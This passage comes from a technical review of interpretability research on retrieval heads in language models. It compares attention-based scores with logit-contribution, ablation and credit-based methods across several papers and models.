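In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 transition heads for German were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads for German. The overlap rose to 28 of the top 50 and 71 of the top 100. The two groups therefore share many heads, but their strongest heads mostly differ. The strongest transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few layers. Errors in matching tokens may account for some of the difference between the groups. When Patel and colleagues compared the matches with human judgements for Chinese, precision was 0.67 and recall was 0.89.

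A paper that tested Qwen in five languages counted any head with a score of at least 0.01 as a retrieval head. It attributes this threshold to Wu and colleagues, but they used 0.1. The lower threshold helps explain why 203 of Qwen's 784 heads (26%) qualified in at least one language, compared with the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found.

The transition heads mattered even when the text and the answer were in the same language. Masking 25 of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 percentage points, while masking 25 ordinary retrieval heads lowered it by 19.5. On one of these tests in Chinese, masking the retrieval heads lowered accuracy more, from 31.4% to 20.7%, compared with 24.8% when the transition heads were masked.

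This method still relies on attention alone. It works for translation because researchers can tell which source token corresponds to each word of the answer, but many questions have no such pairing.

### Scoring what a head writes

Suppose the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", since lower layers could already have brought the name to that position. The original score would not count this as retrieval, because the head writes a different token from the one it attends to. On NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions like this, the best head's average score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on ordinary needle tests.

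In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini propose a score based on direct logit attribution. For each source position $j$, they project the head's contribution onto the unembedding vector $u_y$ of the correct answer token $y$:

$$\phi_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V x_j) \cdot u_y$$

They illustrate the difference with two heads that both read from "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki".

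| | Attention weight | Effect on the logit of "Yuki" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 1.3 |

Ranking by attention would favour head A, although only head B supplies the answer.

A head could also promote "Yuki" from everywhere in the text, for instance because the name is common. To exclude such heads, the method subtracts what a stretch of haystack of the same length contributes on average. For a needle of $n$ tokens among $N$ positions,

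$$\text{contrast}_i = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{ij} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{ij}$$

In a made-up example, the 12 tokens of the needle add 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens, the haystack, add 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the haystack's share is 0.23, so the contrast is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. A head's final score is its average contrast over all steps where the model generated a correct answer token.

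Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by ablating the top heads on 800 new NoLiMa questions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares their words and word order with those of the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Original score, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Original score, on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
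| Attention-only contrast | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, whatever the number of heads.

The attention-only contrast, a control, uses the same formula but replaces $\phi_{ij}$ with the attention weight. It accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.292 to 0.000, so much of the original score's weakness on these questions comes from requiring identical tokens, not from measuring attention. Projecting the output accounts for the other half of the improvement.

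Even that benefit varied between models. In three of the six, ablating the heads found by Logit-Contribution Scoring did more damage than ablating those found by the attention-only control, and in two the damage was about equal. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 heads by attention did more damage, lowering ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by projection.

One possible reason was that the projection ignores what later layers do to a head's output. Gema and colleagues corrected for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map from a layer's vectors to the model's final predictions. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads. But when they ablated only a few, removing the heads it selected did less damage than removing those selected by the uncorrected score, and this reversal remains largely unexplained.

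Gema and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its query with an average query, which changes where the head attends but does not remove its output. The results therefore show that the answers depend on where these heads attend, although the method selected the heads for their output.

Ablating heads that promoted the answer mainly from the haystack did no more harm than ablating random heads. This control addressed the concern that the test was circular, since removing any head that promotes the answer might lower the score. Ablating the top heads also left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts almost intact.

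Results on other long-context tasks were less consistent. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in the Gemma and OLMo models, ablating heads chosen with the original score lowered accuracy more. Gema and colleagues suggest that such questions involve both literal and non-literal retrieval.

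Gema and colleagues also compared their ranking of heads by Logit-Contribution Scoring with a ranking by activation patching in two models. For the patching, they removed or scrambled the needle, inserted one head's output from the normal run, and measured how much the right answer gained on its strongest competitor. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This is well above chance, since two random sets of ten from Qwen's 1,152 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Still, a high score is weak evidence that any single head is essential, so they treat their top heads as mattering as a group.

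### Heads that point and heads that write

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, made a similar comparison in four models that process images as well as text. They gave each model several images and a question about one of them. They then ranked each head as a "pointer" by how often it attended most to the right image, and as a "writer" by how well a small network could be trained to identify that image from the head's output.

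The two rankings shared 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads, whereas unrelated rankings of the models' 1,152 heads would share about nine. Park and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero while the model processed questions such as whether the image with a sofa also contains a bottle. Removing heads that were both pointers and writers lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a modest effect, and removing those that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads.

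The weak result for writers illustrates that a trained network can extract information from a head's output even if the model doesn't use it. The writer score tests whether the output identifies an image, whereas a projection onto the answer tests whether it promotes a particular word. The experiment also doesn't prove that the combination of pointing and writing is what matters, because heads on both lists may simply rank higher on each than heads on only one.

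### Information from the text or from training

A correct answer can come from the document or from what the model learned in training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, separated the heads involved in using each source. In one condition, they gave the model a passage in which a false answer replaced the true one, so that only a model relying on the passage would give the false answer. In the other, they asked the model questions without a passage and kept only the ones it answered correctly.

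To score each head, they used AttnLRP, a method that passes credit for an answer backwards through the network. If $R_h$ is the positive credit that head $h$ receives, its score is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{with passage}}\left[R_h(\text{false answer})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{without passage}}\left[R_h(\text{true answer})\right]$$

They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest parametric heads. No head can belong to both groups, so the method would produce two distinct sets even if many heads did both jobs. The ablations give better evidence that the two groups do different jobs. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing in-context heads noticeably hurt answers based on a passage, while removing parametric heads did the most damage to answers from memory. The same pattern held on a second set of questions that was not used to choose the heads.

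Removing 20 in-context heads chosen by the credit-based method reduced correct answers about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention. The two methods select heads with different functions. Some in-context heads interpret the question, mainly in the middle layers, while others copy the answer in later layers. A model that can't interpret the question will fail even if its retrieval heads are intact. The credit-based method therefore finds heads that matter for answering, but it isn't necessarily five times better at finding heads that retrieve.

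### Ranking heads by ablation

Researchers can also rank heads without measuring attention at all. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They removed each head in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the answer's first token fell:

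$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y) - \log p(y \mid \text{head } h \text{ removed})\right]$$

The researchers patched the 50 heads with the largest effects to test whether each was necessary and sufficient, then discarded those whose removal harmed answers to unrelated questions at least as much as answers to related ones. They kept the best 20 of the remaining heads. A last filter for heads that responded to networking vocabulary left one to nine per model.

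A second search, run as a check, removed heads cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss did the most further damage, and stopped at ten. Three to five of those ten were among the first method's 20, yet removing either set was equally damaging. As with the sentence rankings of Bogdan and colleagues, a mismatch between attention and one causal ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that selecting by attention was wrong.

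Kadir and colleagues also found that a head can be causally important even when its output mostly reveals something other than the retrieved fact. They trained a classifier on the outputs of the 20 heads to detect when a model was retrieving network information. It ranked new examples from the same source perfectly. But it also responded to every question asking for a website's IP address when the prompt contained no record, so it had learned to recognise the question's wording. The last filter removed this error in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

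Kadir and colleagues did not calculate attention scores for comparison. Since their task requires copying a string from the prompt, the original retrieval score might have found many of the same heads.

### When attention is a good guide

Gema and colleagues prove that the original score gives the same ranking as theirs under three conditions: the head writes the token it attends to, different tokens have nearly perpendicular directions, and the head concentrates its attention on one position. Literal copying nearly meets all three.

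*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports finding 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2, an open model. In copying experiments, masking these heads reduced accuracy on needle tests from 100% to 0%, whereas masking 87 other heads did not affect it. Masking retrieval heads in a Qwen model had only a partial effect.

A ranking can pass such a test and still miss important heads or include unimportant ones. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), the retrieval heads identified in Qwen3-VL-8B varied somewhat with the length of the text used to find them. Yet masking heads found in texts of 128,000 tokens reduced accuracy on much shorter texts to 0. Masking heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on the longest texts to 9.1% for text and 0 for images.

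Attention can also identify useful heads in tasks beyond exact copying if researchers know which part of the text the model needs next. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that reason through a list of records one at a time. It selected heads by their attention to the next item's record, and ablations on new inputs showed that these heads helped the model produce that item. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) scored heads by attention between the question and the relevant context. They found that the usefulness of the selected heads depended heavily on the task used to select them.

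Attention is a poorer guide to which heads matter when the answer depends on what the source means. A head may attend to the right sentence but write nothing relevant, as head A does, or supply the answer with a small attention weight, as head B does. Measuring a head's output usually helps in these cases, but in Gemma-3-27B it selected less important heads than attention did.

Even for literal copying, a head with a high retrieval score doesn't necessarily promote the answer. The original rule could count a copy-suppressing head's attention as retrieval even though the head lowers the answer's logit.
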